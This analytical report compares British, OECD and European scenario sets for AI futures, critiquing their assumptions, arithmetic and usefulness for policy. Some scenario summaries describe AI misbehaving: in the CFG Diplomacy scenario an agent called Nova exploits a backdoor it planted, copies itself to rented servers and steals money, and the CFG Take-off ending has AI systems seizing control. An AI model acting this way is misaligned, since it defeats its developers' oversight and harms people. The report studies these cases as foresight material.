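Take-Off has more job losses but much larger productivity gains, and more of the money returns to the British economy. Asset owners spend heavily on luxuries, and investors build AI infrastructure in the UK. If owners and investors in the example together put £8 million into the British economy, demand rises by £1 million even though the former staff are no better off. Economists call such an economy K-shaped because some incomes rise while others fall.

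The mechanism makes sense, but GO-Science does not explain why so much of the money reaches Britain in Take-Off. More profit should go abroad than in Transformation Economy, because an American partnership controls the best systems and Britain has lost much of its influence. The physical and regulatory obstacles that hold back British data centres in Transformation Economy are also mostly absent in Take-Off, although the UK government takes no new action in either scenario. The British boom in Take-Off therefore looks more like an assumption about investment than a result of faster AI, and the Treasury should not count on it.

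GO-Science is inconsistent about growth in Transformation Economy. It writes that weak demand cancels almost all the extra growth expected from AI, which would leave a small gain, but also that AI reduces growth. It gives no figures for growth or unemployment that could resolve this, and says that further modelling is under way.

### What became of the 2023 scenarios

In an annex, GO-Science matches each new scenario with the most similar old one and explains some of the changes in score. The table below leaves out displacement, which had no score in 2023.

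| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 3, use from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Capability from 4 to 3, safety from 5 to 4, use from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Access from 1 to 2, safety from 4 to 1, use from 5 to 4, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
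| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | No direct successor |
| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario |

The access score for Slow Burn comes from the scenario's narrative and is higher than the 2 in the annex. GO-Science does not mention the difference. The higher score fits the narrative better, because in this scenario open models have gained on closed ones and competition has made AI affordable.

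GO-Science gave Open Frontier, its updated version of the Wild West scenario, a capability score of 1, down from 3, because it is meant to show a slowdown. Its AI is still far stronger than in the original, where typical achievements were long videos and convincing copies of people's voices. The capability score for AI Disrupts the Workforce also fell, from 4 to 3, even though its AI changed from specialised tools to systems that can do most remote work. The annex doesn't explain this drop. The scenario's score for use rose because job losses can't become widespread until many firms adopt AI. Slow Burn scores 1 for adoption because GO-Science wanted it to show the lowest plausible level.

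The largest change is to Knife's Edge, whose safety score fell from 4 to 1 when it became Take-Off. The new score reflects the danger better, but the rewrite removed the original dilemma, in which officials had to consider halting a system that might be harmless and that the economy relied on. Readers of Take-Off know from the beginning that the system is dangerous, so shutting it down is obviously right, and officials can't learn from the exercise how much harm a false alarm would do.

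GO-Science merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because the two scenarios overlapped. Both involve AI with harmful goals or methods, but in the old scenario anyone could run the most powerful agents, whereas in Take-Off notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. The only new scenario with a top score for access has the lowest score for capability, so officials can no longer test their plans against a scenario in which the most powerful models are open. This gap is hard to justify because, according to GO-Science's own evidence, open models are only about three months behind closed ones.

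### What officials cannot test with the new set

Take-Off is the only scenario with very fast progress, and it is also the least secure. It has the worst job losses and ties for the lowest cooperation score. If a plan fails in this scenario, officials cannot tell whether the speed of progress, the disobedient AI or the arms race caused the failure. Any measure that slows AI down will also look wise, because the only scenario with very fast progress is dangerous. The 2023 set had two scenarios with top capability, one of which scored well for safety.

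GO-Science has reasons to link speed with danger, since safety measures tend to lag when capability rises quickly and countries in a race are more likely to cut corners. But its evidence annex also says that poor security could push countries to cooperate, which is how the Augmented Growth scenario comes about. Such cooperation could also arise during a take-off. A scenario in which AI outperformed every expert and reliably obeyed its operators would raise its own hard questions, including about mass unemployment and the operators' power.

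Departments can partly fill the gap themselves. GO-Science sets out the capability trajectories separately and suggests using them on their own, so a team could combine the fastest trajectory with good security. The health department has already adapted the scenarios for its own use.

The set also lacks a future in which AI is highly capable but few people use it. GO-Science acknowledges that it generally assumed higher capability would lead to higher adoption, and no scenario with a capability score above 1 scores less than 4 for adoption. GO-Science also accepts that law, culture, slow-moving organisations or restricted access could keep adoption low, which would mean fewer job losses. The older set was better in this respect because one of its scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, combined a 5 for capability with a 2 for use.

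The evidence in the 2026 report makes low adoption plausible. Only about a quarter of British firms were using AI, and less than a third of employees in those firms used it. In one study GO-Science cites, 90 percent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even where the AI's advice was rated higher for quality. A government preparing for sudden job losses in 2029 should therefore also prepare for the possibility that most employers will not be ready to use AI models that are already capable of the work.

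The high-adoption scenarios depend on several other conditions, all of which GO-Science calls highly uncertain. Global computing power has to keep growing exponentially, and training has to keep getting more efficient. AI has to become much cheaper than an employee. Britain has to keep its access to foreign models, and neither a public backlash nor a large redistribution programme can hold back adoption. GO-Science recommends more modelling of the technical limits, because shortages of energy, data or computing power could restrict AI in many futures.

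GO-Science also thinks that public trust could be among the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led the government to act, but the policy-off rule keeps any such action out of the scenarios. No axis covers loneliness, inequality or the quality of work. These issues appear in the narratives, and in Take-Off, for example, some young people prefer AI companions to human friends, but GO-Science leaves policy teams to work out the consequences.

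## How the OECD graded nine capabilities to describe 2030

Each British scenario combines assumptions about AI, politics, security and jobs. In their paper for the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues vary only how capable the best AI systems are in 2030. They leave out who owns the systems, how many people use them and how governments respond. Their four scenarios range from almost no progress after 2025 to AI that equals people at most or all mental work. They score the AI in each scenario on nine abilities.

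### The Expert Group on AI Futures

The scenarios grew out of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which began work in July 2023. Its co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist; Francesca Rossi, IBM's head of AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) reports that experts broadly agreed that governments should plan for AGI well in advance, although they differed on its likelihood and timing.

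In its first year the group identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to the OECD. It then picked ten of each as priorities for the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. One member wanted the group to study "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically and little else changes.

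At a meeting in November 2024, members favoured scenarios about AI capabilities, with later work on sectors such as health and education, according to a summary published in March 2025 (OECD, 2025). The co-chairs proposed four levels of progress by 2035 and wanted to estimate how likely each was. Several experts objected that the scenarios formed a single line of rising capability, and some doubted that anyone could draw policy conclusions without knowing who would use the systems and how. Others thought that scenarios needed narrow limits to be rigorous. A proposed compromise would start with technical capability and add the context later. Experts also pressed for a date earlier than 2035, because AI could advance very quickly. The 2026 paper follows most of this advice, but it gives no likelihoods.

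### Nine scales from 1 to 5

The scores use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in a trial version in mid-2025. The OECD says more than 50 experts worked on them over five years. The indicators compare AI with human abilities. Level 1 covers problems that researchers solved long ago, and level 5 requires AI to reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Most AI benchmarks measure how well a model answers a set of test questions, and officials can learn little from that about what work the model could do.

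The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for November 2024:

| Ability | Level | What AI could do, and what it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Worked in many languages with text, speech and images, but reasoned unreliably and made up facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Recognised basic emotional signals, but had limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Handled complex professional problems in a conventional form, but was too brittle outside them |
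| Creativity | 3 | Produced valuable and sometimes surprising work, though language models rarely went far beyond their training data |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Monitored its own understanding, but struggled with unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Applied what it had learned to new situations, but did not learn in real time |
| Vision | 3 | Coped with modest changes in lighting and appearance, but not large ones |
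| Physical manipulation | 2 | Handled varied objects in controlled settings, but not in cluttered, changing ones |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Did short, simple tasks in mostly static places, but was unreliable at tasks with several steps |

The experts put the steps that AI had already achieved at the bottom of each scale and the remaining ones at the top, so a rating of 3 doesn't mean three-fifths of human ability. The OECD acknowledges that this ordering is partly why every rating came out at 2 or 3. Steps on different scales may also differ in difficulty. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* adds that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert.

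No single system had all nine scores. Each rating describes the best system of any kind in its field. For creativity, the example is AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, while language models typically reached only level 2. Hobbs and colleagues use the ratings as the starting point for frontier AI in general, which makes the general-purpose models of 2024 look more creative than the raters thought they were.

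### The four scenarios

| Ability | Late 2024 and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
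| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In **Progress Stalls**, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They are easier to use and more businesses have built products on them, but they still invent facts and lose track of long tasks. Hobbs and colleagues compare this with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose greatly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

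Their evidence for a stall includes GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model. It cost $150 per million output tokens (fragments of words), compared with $10 for GPT-4o, yet users did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. Users did not prefer GPT-5 either, although it scored 99.6 percent on a mathematics competition where GPT-4o scored 42 percent. Some of the experts thought that many users would never notice such gains because they don't ask for difficult mathematics, which would make user ratings poor evidence of a technical ceiling.

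In **Progress Slows**, four of the nine scores rise by one level. AI becomes a useful assistant for computer tasks that would take a person hours or days, if someone defines the task clearly and reviews important decisions. Robots remain mostly in places such as warehouses and laboratories. The OECD compares this to antibiotics research, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s because researchers had found the easy ones.

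One possible cause is that developers now train models to reason by rewarding answers a computer can check, which works well in mathematics and programming but may not carry over to other subjects. Another is cost. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used roughly a hundred times as much computing power as the last, and investors could lose patience if the returns shrink. They had not by 2025, when Goldman Sachs projected that the five highest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion over two years.

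In **Progress Continues**, AI completes many digital projects that would take a professional about a month. People set the goals and limits, and the AI works out the rest. Robots can do some complex jobs outside factories. The historical parallel is Moore's law, under which the power of computer chips doubled about every two years for five decades.

This scenario needs a steady supply of computing power and new ideas. According to one estimate in the paper, developers could train a model in 2030 with 10,000 times the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Such a training run might draw 6 gigawatts, nearly a third of what all American data centres used at the time of the estimate. Better algorithms would also help. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

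**Progress Accelerates** assumes that AI increasingly contributes to its own development, alongside larger training runs and new breakthroughs. AI matches people on all the mental abilities, pursues broad strategic goals and revises them when circumstances change. Robots improve too, but most still perform worse than people. The precedent is DNA sequencing, where new methods made costs fall at an accelerating rate between 2000 and 2020.

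The evidence on whether AI speeds up programming was mixed when Hobbs and colleagues wrote. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers given AI assistants completed tasks at a 26 percent higher rate. In another trial, experienced developers were about 20 percent slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. Even large gains in programming might not speed up AI research much if laboratories lacked the computing power to run more experiments.

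The Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios have the same scores for language and social interaction, so an official who judged progress by talking to a chatbot could easily confuse them. A better test is whether the system can learn a job while doing it. In Progress Continues, developers only approximate this ability by giving systems larger working memories and retraining them often. Experts had similarly told the OECD in March 2025 that regular updates to a model could have many of the same effects as continual learning.

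### Eight variants

The main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at roughly the same rates relative to one another. Each scenario has two variants in which this assumption doesn't hold.

| Variant | Main scenario | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| A. AI as a Narrow Tool | Progress Stalls | Problem solving from 2 to 3 |
| B. Simple AI Agents | Progress Stalls | Metacognition from 2 to 3 |
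| C. Simple Robots | Progress Slows | Manipulation and robotic intelligence from 2 to 3 |
| D. Socially-Limited AI | Progress Slows | Social interaction from 3 to 2 |
| E. Forgetful AI | Progress Continues | Social interaction from 3 to 2, problem solving and knowledge from 4 to 3 |
| F. Digital-Only AI | Progress Continues | Vision from 4 to 3, manipulation and robotic intelligence from 3 to 2 |
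| G. Artificial General Intelligence | Progress Accelerates | Manipulation and robotic intelligence from 4 to 5 |
| H. Superintelligence | Progress Accelerates | Manipulation and robotic intelligence from 4 to 5, everything else above 5 |

Suppose a labour ministry wants to retrain office workers for construction and care work. In Digital-Only AI, the plan makes sense because AI is very good at office tasks and robots can still do little outside controlled settings. In Forgetful AI, robots are better but office systems are worse. The office systems can carry out tasks with many steps, but they can't durably learn things missing from their training data, such as how a particular office works or what a client agreed to last year. Experienced staff therefore stay valuable, and the ministry might do better to help young people gain that experience. Both are versions of Progress Continues, and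 a ministry that used only that main scenario would miss the difference.

Variant B also shows that agents could become useful even if general ability stalls. With only one score raised by one level, AI does simple computer jobs for users with acceptable reliability, and harder ones in software engineering.

The AGI variant requires level 5 on all nine scales, which the OECD has suggested as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. The scales include physical skill, so Progress Accelerates falls just short of AGI. It would qualify under GO-Science's definition, which covers only cognitive tasks. Superintelligence goes beyond the top of the scales, so its scores can't show how far it exceeds human ability.

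### Projecting the length of tasks

Hobbs and colleagues also projected METR's time horizons to 2030. They did so for seven kinds of task and had the best data for software engineering. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person 26 minutes, with an 80 percent success rate, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. The end of 2030 is 64 months later, which allows 64 ÷ 7 ≈ 9.1 doublings:

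26 minutes × 2^(64/7) ≈ 14,700 minutes ≈ 245 hours

At 40 hours a week, this is about six weeks of work. The same calculation to mid-2030 gives 135 hours, or three to four weeks. The projection agrees fairly well with the month-long projects in Progress Continues. It doesn't support the claim that AI completes them "with high reliability", because the system still fails one task in five at this horizon.

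The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every ten months, it will be 37 hours at the end of 2030, just under a working week. If it doubles every five months, it will be about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work.

Annex D of the paper uses a different method for the faster and slower scenarios, changing the doubling time with each doubling. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last. If the first takes 7 months, the next four take about 9, 12, 15 and 20 months. The five doublings take 63 months in total and turn 26 minutes into about 14 hours. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The table compares these calculations with the paper's own figures, which use a 50 percent success rate and end in mid-2030.

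| Scenario | Assumption | 80 percent success, end of 2030 (calculated here) | 50 percent success, mid-2030 (Annex D method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | The horizon doubles once and stops | 52 minutes | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 14 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every seven months | 245 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time | More than a month | More than a month |

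The paper's figure of 24 days assumes 24-hour days. The paper starts from 137 minutes, and eight doublings make 35,072 minutes. A person with a normal job would need more than three months to do that much work. The paper's one-month limit is also a calendar month, of 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours.

Without a limit, the formula predicts infinitely long tasks by the middle of 2031. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 70 months. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 percent figure "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30 percent faster and in 2034 if it were 3 percent faster. With no acceleration, it could still arrive by 2037, unless shortages of energy or other resources slowed progress after 2030.

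The results are very different for other kinds of task. Cars with Tesla's self-driving software could drive for 93 minutes without help, a figure that was doubling only every 20 months, so it reaches about a day in both of the faster scenarios. For general computer use, the horizon was under two minutes but was doubling every four months. It reaches three hours in Progress Slows and more than a month in Progress Continues. The trends outside software are based on less data, so the gap between those two projections is a weak basis for office automation policy.

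The paper also contains a probable copying error. The text gives GPT-5's horizon at 50 percent success as 217 minutes, but the table gives 137 minutes, which is 2 hours and 17 minutes. Using the higher number would bring the projections forward by less than five months. Hobbs and colleagues treated the projections as one of many inputs to the scenarios.

### What the experts expected

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics and used evidence available up to October 2025. Eight were academics, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and the ninth, Jonas Sandbrink, worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. They interviewed no one from AI companies, which avoids the commercial interest that worried the UK government but leaves out the people who know most about unreleased models. The Expert Group then reviewed the scenarios.

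The choice of specialists suits a paper about technology, but investors could also cause a stall. Participants in the OECD meeting in March 2025 thought a plateau would probably mean a collapse in AI investment, and an economist could have helped with that subject.

The nine expected levels of performance by 2030 that matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. They predicted quick gains in mathematics, programming and digital assistants, and slower ones in robotics, creativity and long-range planning. They disagreed about whether better reasoning would extend to making long plans in complicated, changing situations. Some thought AI could match or surpass people by 2030, while others doubted it would do so even within decades. Some considered a complete halt in progress plausible.

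Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to rule out any of the four scenarios or their variants. This is a weak standard, because a scenario can meet it even if most of the experts find it unlikely. The executive summary reports that the experts agreed with the conclusion but omits that their expectations fell in the middle two scenarios. An official who reads only this two-page summary would reasonably assume the experts had no view about which outcomes to expect.

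### Can so wide a range guide a decision?

Hobbs and colleagues argue that even a range from no progress to superintelligence is useful because governments need a common baseline and should prepare for both continued and stalled progress. The argument is sound as a warning against relying on one forecast, but a range this wide could justify almost any policy and doesn't help a ministry decide what to do first. The work by Hobbs and colleagues also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

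The individual scores are more helpful than the overall range because a decision may depend on only one or two of them. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, current systems are unlikely to affect jobs that require level 4 abilities, such as working in unknown environments. The OECD has since compared AI's levels on the nine scales with what different occupations require. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* explains that a smaller gap between the two means greater exposure to AI, but not necessarily job losses.

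A ministry could make the same comparison with the scores for 2030. For example, one occupation might need level 4 problem solving but no physical skill, while another needs level 4 robotic intelligence. If AI meets all their other requirements, the first becomes exposed in the Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates scenarios, and the second only in Progress Accelerates. The ministry should therefore review the first occupation sooner, and it can see this without deciding which scenario is most likely.

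The scores don't give the ministry an estimate of how many people will lose their jobs, or a timetable. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, so two countries with the same scores in 2030 could have had very different amounts of time to adapt.

Such a wide range is probably most useful for planning policies that a government can expand or withdraw. For example, a government could prepare a retraining programme now and increase the funding when AI reaches level 4 in problem solving. It would need current ratings to do this, but the paper's ratings predate the AI agents of 2025. The OECD planned the first update for early 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts for abilities that public tests don't cover.

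## Scenarios written for the European Union and the United Nations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its five scenarios around politics, which the OECD kept out of its own. CFG wanted to know what happens to Europe when American and Chinese companies and governments make most of the important decisions about AI. The European Commission has also paid for a set of scenarios, and Europe does much better in most of them than in CFG's.

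### Nine questions about the future

CFG started with 25 factors that could change a major decision, such as how governments spend billions on AI, and kept the nine it considered most independent of one another. It dropped a global recession because its main effect would be to cut off money for AI development, and job losses because they depend on how well AI can work alone. The published lists contain only 22 of the 25 factors.

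| Question | What counts as a yes |
|---|---|
| Are AI agents economically useful? | They reliably plan and carry out well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps. |
| Can AI automate AI research? | Agents could make the whole process at least three times faster. |
| Do guardrails prevent misuse? | Closed models and biological design tools are safe enough to prevent, for example, an attack that kills more than a million people. |
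| Is there a scalable way to align AI? | Developers can make AI share their goals even when people can no longer judge its work. |
| Is the American lead narrow? | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. |
| Is there a clear front-runner? | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors. |
| Are powerful open-weight models available? | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. |
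| Is the US–China rivalry escalating? | Both governments have launched big projects, worth over $10 billion for example, to win the race. |
| Is there an international agreement? | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on the most powerful models. |

The thresholds improve on the British axes because they are easier to check. Officials could argue for a long time about whether the world scores 3 or 4 for security, but they can usually find out whether China's best model is less than a year behind.

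However, none of the nine questions is about Europe, apart from the condition that the EU joins the agreement. CFG did not ask whether Europe has a competitive AI company or whether American firms might withdraw their services, though both matter a great deal in the finished stories.

### Cutting 512 worlds to ten

CFG used morphological analysis, as GO-Science had, to reduce the 512 possible combinations of answers. It rejected pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and gave four examples:

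- AI research is not automated, and nobody has solved alignment.
- The US and China are in an arms race, but AI research is not automated.
- One developer has a clear lead and America's lead over China is narrow, without an international agreement.
- Powerful open models exist, and nobody misuses them on a large scale.

Each rejected pair removes 2⁷ = 128 worlds, and the triplet removes 2⁶ = 64. Some worlds fall under more than one rule, so the four rules together leave 210 worlds. CFG then reduced these to about ten stories through internal discussion and by grouping similar worlds, a process outsiders cannot reproduce.

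The examples also contain mistakes. The first rule would remove worlds like Plateau and Big AI, two of the five final scenarios, since neither story describes automated research or a solution to alignment. CFG reasoned that alignment matters less when AI is weaker, but that justifies ignoring alignment in those worlds, not deleting them. In explaining the third rule, CFG defines a narrow American lead as at least a year, which contradicts its own table. The settings it lists for the fourth rule describe weak guardrails, the situation it meant to keep.

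The fourth rule is questionable even without the mistake. CFG accepted that open models might cause no large-scale harm, but thought stories about misuse were more useful to policymakers. The 2023 British set had the same bias. CFG's finished stories are fairer to open models than its rule, because in one, open European models give customers an alternative to the large American companies.

### The experts and the borrowed methods

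CFG based its consultation loosely on the Delphi method, in which experts comment over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what others think. It sent out drafts in September 2024 and held feedback sessions that November. Like the OECD, it excluded people who worked for AI companies. It says it consulted 20 experts but names 18, most of them from American, British or Canadian organisations. Although the scenarios are aimed at Brussels, only one of the named experts has an EU institution among her listed affiliations, and she had already left it.

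The feedback changed the stories. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to war, but advisers suggested that it could also end in a long, hostile standoff, so CFG wrote both endings. CFG also rewrote an ending of its fastest scenario after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in early 2025 how strong open models had become, but the formal sessions were over by then.

CFG also borrowed from older scenario projects. RAND's *Emerging Technology Beyond 2035* connects new capabilities to particular military and political crises. Shell's energy scenarios show how shortages and supply chains can speed up or hold back a technology. The socio-economic scenarios of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, combine stories about society with detailed modelling.

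CFG took little of that modelling. It projected only two quantities, the computing power behind the largest training run and AI's score on a test of AI research tasks, and it chose the numbers to match the stories. They therefore can't show whether a story is realistic, and in at least one case they don't match it. In the fastest scenario, computing power for training grows more than fivefold a year, but the projection starts at 3.5 times a year and slows down from there. Even without the slowdown, four years of growth from the 2024 level would give:

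4.6 × 10²⁶ × 3.5⁴ ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁸ operations

In the story, developers have already passed 10²⁹ by the summer of 2028.

### The five stories

| Scenario | Main story | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs out, and investment dries up. | Cheap, modest AI tools spread, and people have time to adapt. | Hackers exploit a powerful open model. |
| Big AI | Five American companies dominate, and Washington moves against open models. | A European company becomes competitive. | American firms suspend their services in the EU. |
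| Diplomacy | An AI system escapes its developer, and governments start to cooperate. | An international treaty licenses advanced AI. | Cooperation stalls, and the US and China start racing again. |
| Arms Race | The US and China run secret state projects. | They go to war over Taiwan. | They agree to a fragile truce, and Europe becomes a third power. |
| Take-off | AI takes over AI research and then runs whole organisations. | People become rich but lose influence. | AI systems seize control. |

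The second ending of Plateau hardly fits the scenario's premise that bigger models stop bringing big gains, because in it a huge training run produces a much more reliable agent. A rival releases a similar model with open weights four months later, and outsiders remove its safeguards by December 2027. Ransomware then hits retailers and local governments, and the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers. European officials can learn more from this ending about open models than about slow progress.

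Big AI has the most useful pair of endings for European policy. In both, the US restricts large open models. In one, Europe nearly finishes its first AI "gigafactory", a very large computing centre, and the European firm NimbusAI trains a model that rivals the leading American systems at most popular tasks. Europe copes when one of the five American giants leaves the EU. In the other, Europe has no such alternative. Two giants leave during a dispute over regulation. The other three lobby for weaker rules and then start suspending their services too, and governments struggle to keep essential digital systems running. CFG doesn't explain why the gigafactory succeeds in one ending after quarrels between member states had delayed it in the main story. An official would have to work that out before using the scenario to argue for more spending.

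Take-off is the least useful of the five scenarios for Europe. The EU gives up on building its own leading model, moves closer to China and relies on open Chinese agents. In 2029 terrorists use one of these agents to help design a virus, and the authorities narrowly prevent an epidemic. After that, Europe is barely mentioned. In the darker ending, AI systems with conflicting goals build a joint successor, which by 2196 keeps the remaining 220 million people in comfortable enclaves. It is hard to see which European policy anyone could test against such an outcome.

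### How the arms race affects Europe

CFG explains the settings behind the Arms Race scenario in more detail than those behind its other scenarios. The settings are automated AI research, a narrow American lead, an escalating US–China rivalry, and no international agreement.

Because AI research speeds up and the lead is narrow, the US and China each fear that the other could soon gain a permanent advantage. In 2026 the US secretly brings its three leading AI companies together in government data centres. China finds out, merges its own AI companies into a consortium and stops publishing open models. In 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of several American models, and China catches up.

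Europe suffers from decisions it had no part in. Washington retaliates by banning European manufacturers from selling chipmaking equipment and spare parts to China, without warning the EU. The president of the European Commission responds by publicly hinting at the secret American project. The US threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe, and European leaders soften their criticism because businesses depend on those products and Ukraine depends on American support. The story doesn't mention that European developers, who had built their systems on Chinese open models, would probably fall further behind once China stops releasing them.

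In 2028 China offers to pause military AI and links the offer to its plans for Taiwan. The US refuses because neither side could check whether the other was complying. In the first ending, China invades, largely automated command systems order strikes within seconds, and both countries attack each other's data centres.

In the second ending, China blockades Taiwan instead. After a nuclear standoff, the US and China pause some military projects, and the EU and several neutral countries send auditors to data centres and chip factories. The EU argues that it can't monitor technology it doesn't understand, and gets permission to build its own advanced AI under joint American and Chinese supervision. This seems optimistic, since the US had threatened to withdraw its AI products from Europe only a year or two earlier.

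One ending is a war and the other a truce. The nine settings appear to be the same in both, and the endings differ because of a Chinese decision about Taiwan. CFG considered Taiwan and the theft of AI models as possible core factors and rejected both, yet they drive much of the plot. A ministry that uses this scenario should vary these two factors separately, for instance by asking what Europe would do if the theft failed.

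### The United Nations in the Diplomacy scenario

The UN has its largest role in Diplomacy. A user tells Nova, a popular AI agent, to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds a backdoor it had planted in its developer's systems, copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before the developer shuts the copies down. Governments then discuss a UN agency to monitor AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Some want a new body, while others prefer to expand the IAEA.

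They still haven't decided in February 2029, when a leading American company says it can no longer make its newest model safe and asks for a ban on anything more powerful. The US and China agree only to keep such models from the public, and continue to develop them in secure data centres.

In the hopeful ending, researchers learn to detect when an AI system is being deceptive, and dozens of countries sign a treaty in 2031. The IAEA enforces it because there is little time to set up anything else. Licensed companies pay a fee and a 25 percent tax on AI, and the treaty countries divide the money according to population and development needs. In the other ending, outside researchers can't study the most powerful models because nobody is allowed to release them, and safety work falls behind. In 2031 both governments announce limited research projects that use the withheld AI. They publicly describe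 the projects as a way to build confidence, but their generals treat them as a race for a scientific lead.

CFG scrutinises the treaty less than the truce in Arms Race, where it points out that satellites can miss small underground data centres and that inspectors can't easily distinguish ordinary use of AI from secret training. The hopeful ending relies on audits and inspections without addressing these difficulties, which the IAEA would also face. UN officials who work on disarmament should read the two scenarios together. Those who work on development will find less to use, because the stories contain little about poorer countries beyond the shared tax and a brief reference to software firms that can't afford the best agents.

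### What CFG concluded for policy

CFG concludes from the stories that AI could speed up its own development and that current safety methods may not keep up. It also warns that power could become concentrated among those who control models, chips and data centres, which it considers a particular danger for the EU. In CFG's view, open models can reduce that concentration, but countries that rely on them need strong defences against misuse.

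CFG also concludes that business as usual is unlikely, but its press release, *Business as usual AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, calls it impossible. Five invented scenarios can't rule out other outcomes. Plateau's calm ending is even quite close to business as usual, since by 2029 most people see AI as "just another tool in society's toolkit". The press release is more convincing about speed, noting that the EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act while the technology kept changing.

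In a follow-up, CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators scored more than 40 possible policies for urgency, political and practical difficulty, and performance across the five scenarios, and kept 20. The six most urgent include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure, and making it easier to build data centres in special zones. Europe hosts only about 5 percent of the world's computing power for AI.

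Another of the six is a single European capital market, which would make it easier for AI companies to raise money. CFG considers this critical in Big AI and Arms Race but less urgent in Plateau, and rates its political chances as low. This is a problem for the whole programme, because CFG says the 20 policies work as a system and warns governments against choosing only some of them. A more practical list would show which policies are still worth having if the capital market is never created.

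Selecting policies that work in every scenario also favours those that few people would oppose in any future, such as more money for start-ups and better cyber defence, which were sensible even without the scenarios. It tends to leave out the harder decisions about policies that help in one future and do harm in another, such as restrictions on open models.

### What the EU institutions have published

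The Commission's set is the closest official European equivalent to the British one. Beckert and Cuhls, in *What can Europe's AI-future look like?*, describe five scenarios for 2040 that Commission representatives wrote with outside experts:

- Europe takes the lead with a new kind of AI, while American and Chinese companies remain committed to generative models.
- A serious AI accident makes the public demand safety, and Europe's trustworthy, specialised systems gradually succeed.
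- Europe rearms, invests heavily in infrastructure and training, and joins the leading group.
- Large companies own AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence and partly makes its own decisions. Europe builds services on top of it, especially in education.
- Companies never get AI's factual errors under control, the investment bubble bursts, and stock markets crash around the world.

Europe catches up or takes the lead in three of the five scenarios. Cuhls, who organised the process, stresses that this requires considerable effort. But that effort is already part of each story, so officials can't use these scenarios to find out whether more research funding would work. The scenarios are better suited to backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it.

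The first scenario needs the most scrutiny because the experts did not specify which technology would put Europe ahead, and they assumed that the tech giants would be too committed to their current methods to switch. In the CFG stories, rivals copy major breakthroughs within months, often by hiring the researchers. A European discovery could spread just as fast, and the companies with the most computing power would probably benefit first.

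According to Fraunhofer ISI's *The Futures of AI*, the project was meant to inform EU research and innovation policy. The project's final report, *The futures of artificial intelligence* (Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026), presents three scenarios instead of five. It attributes Europe's uneven use of AI to fragmented markets, poor access to data, and shortages of skills and investment.

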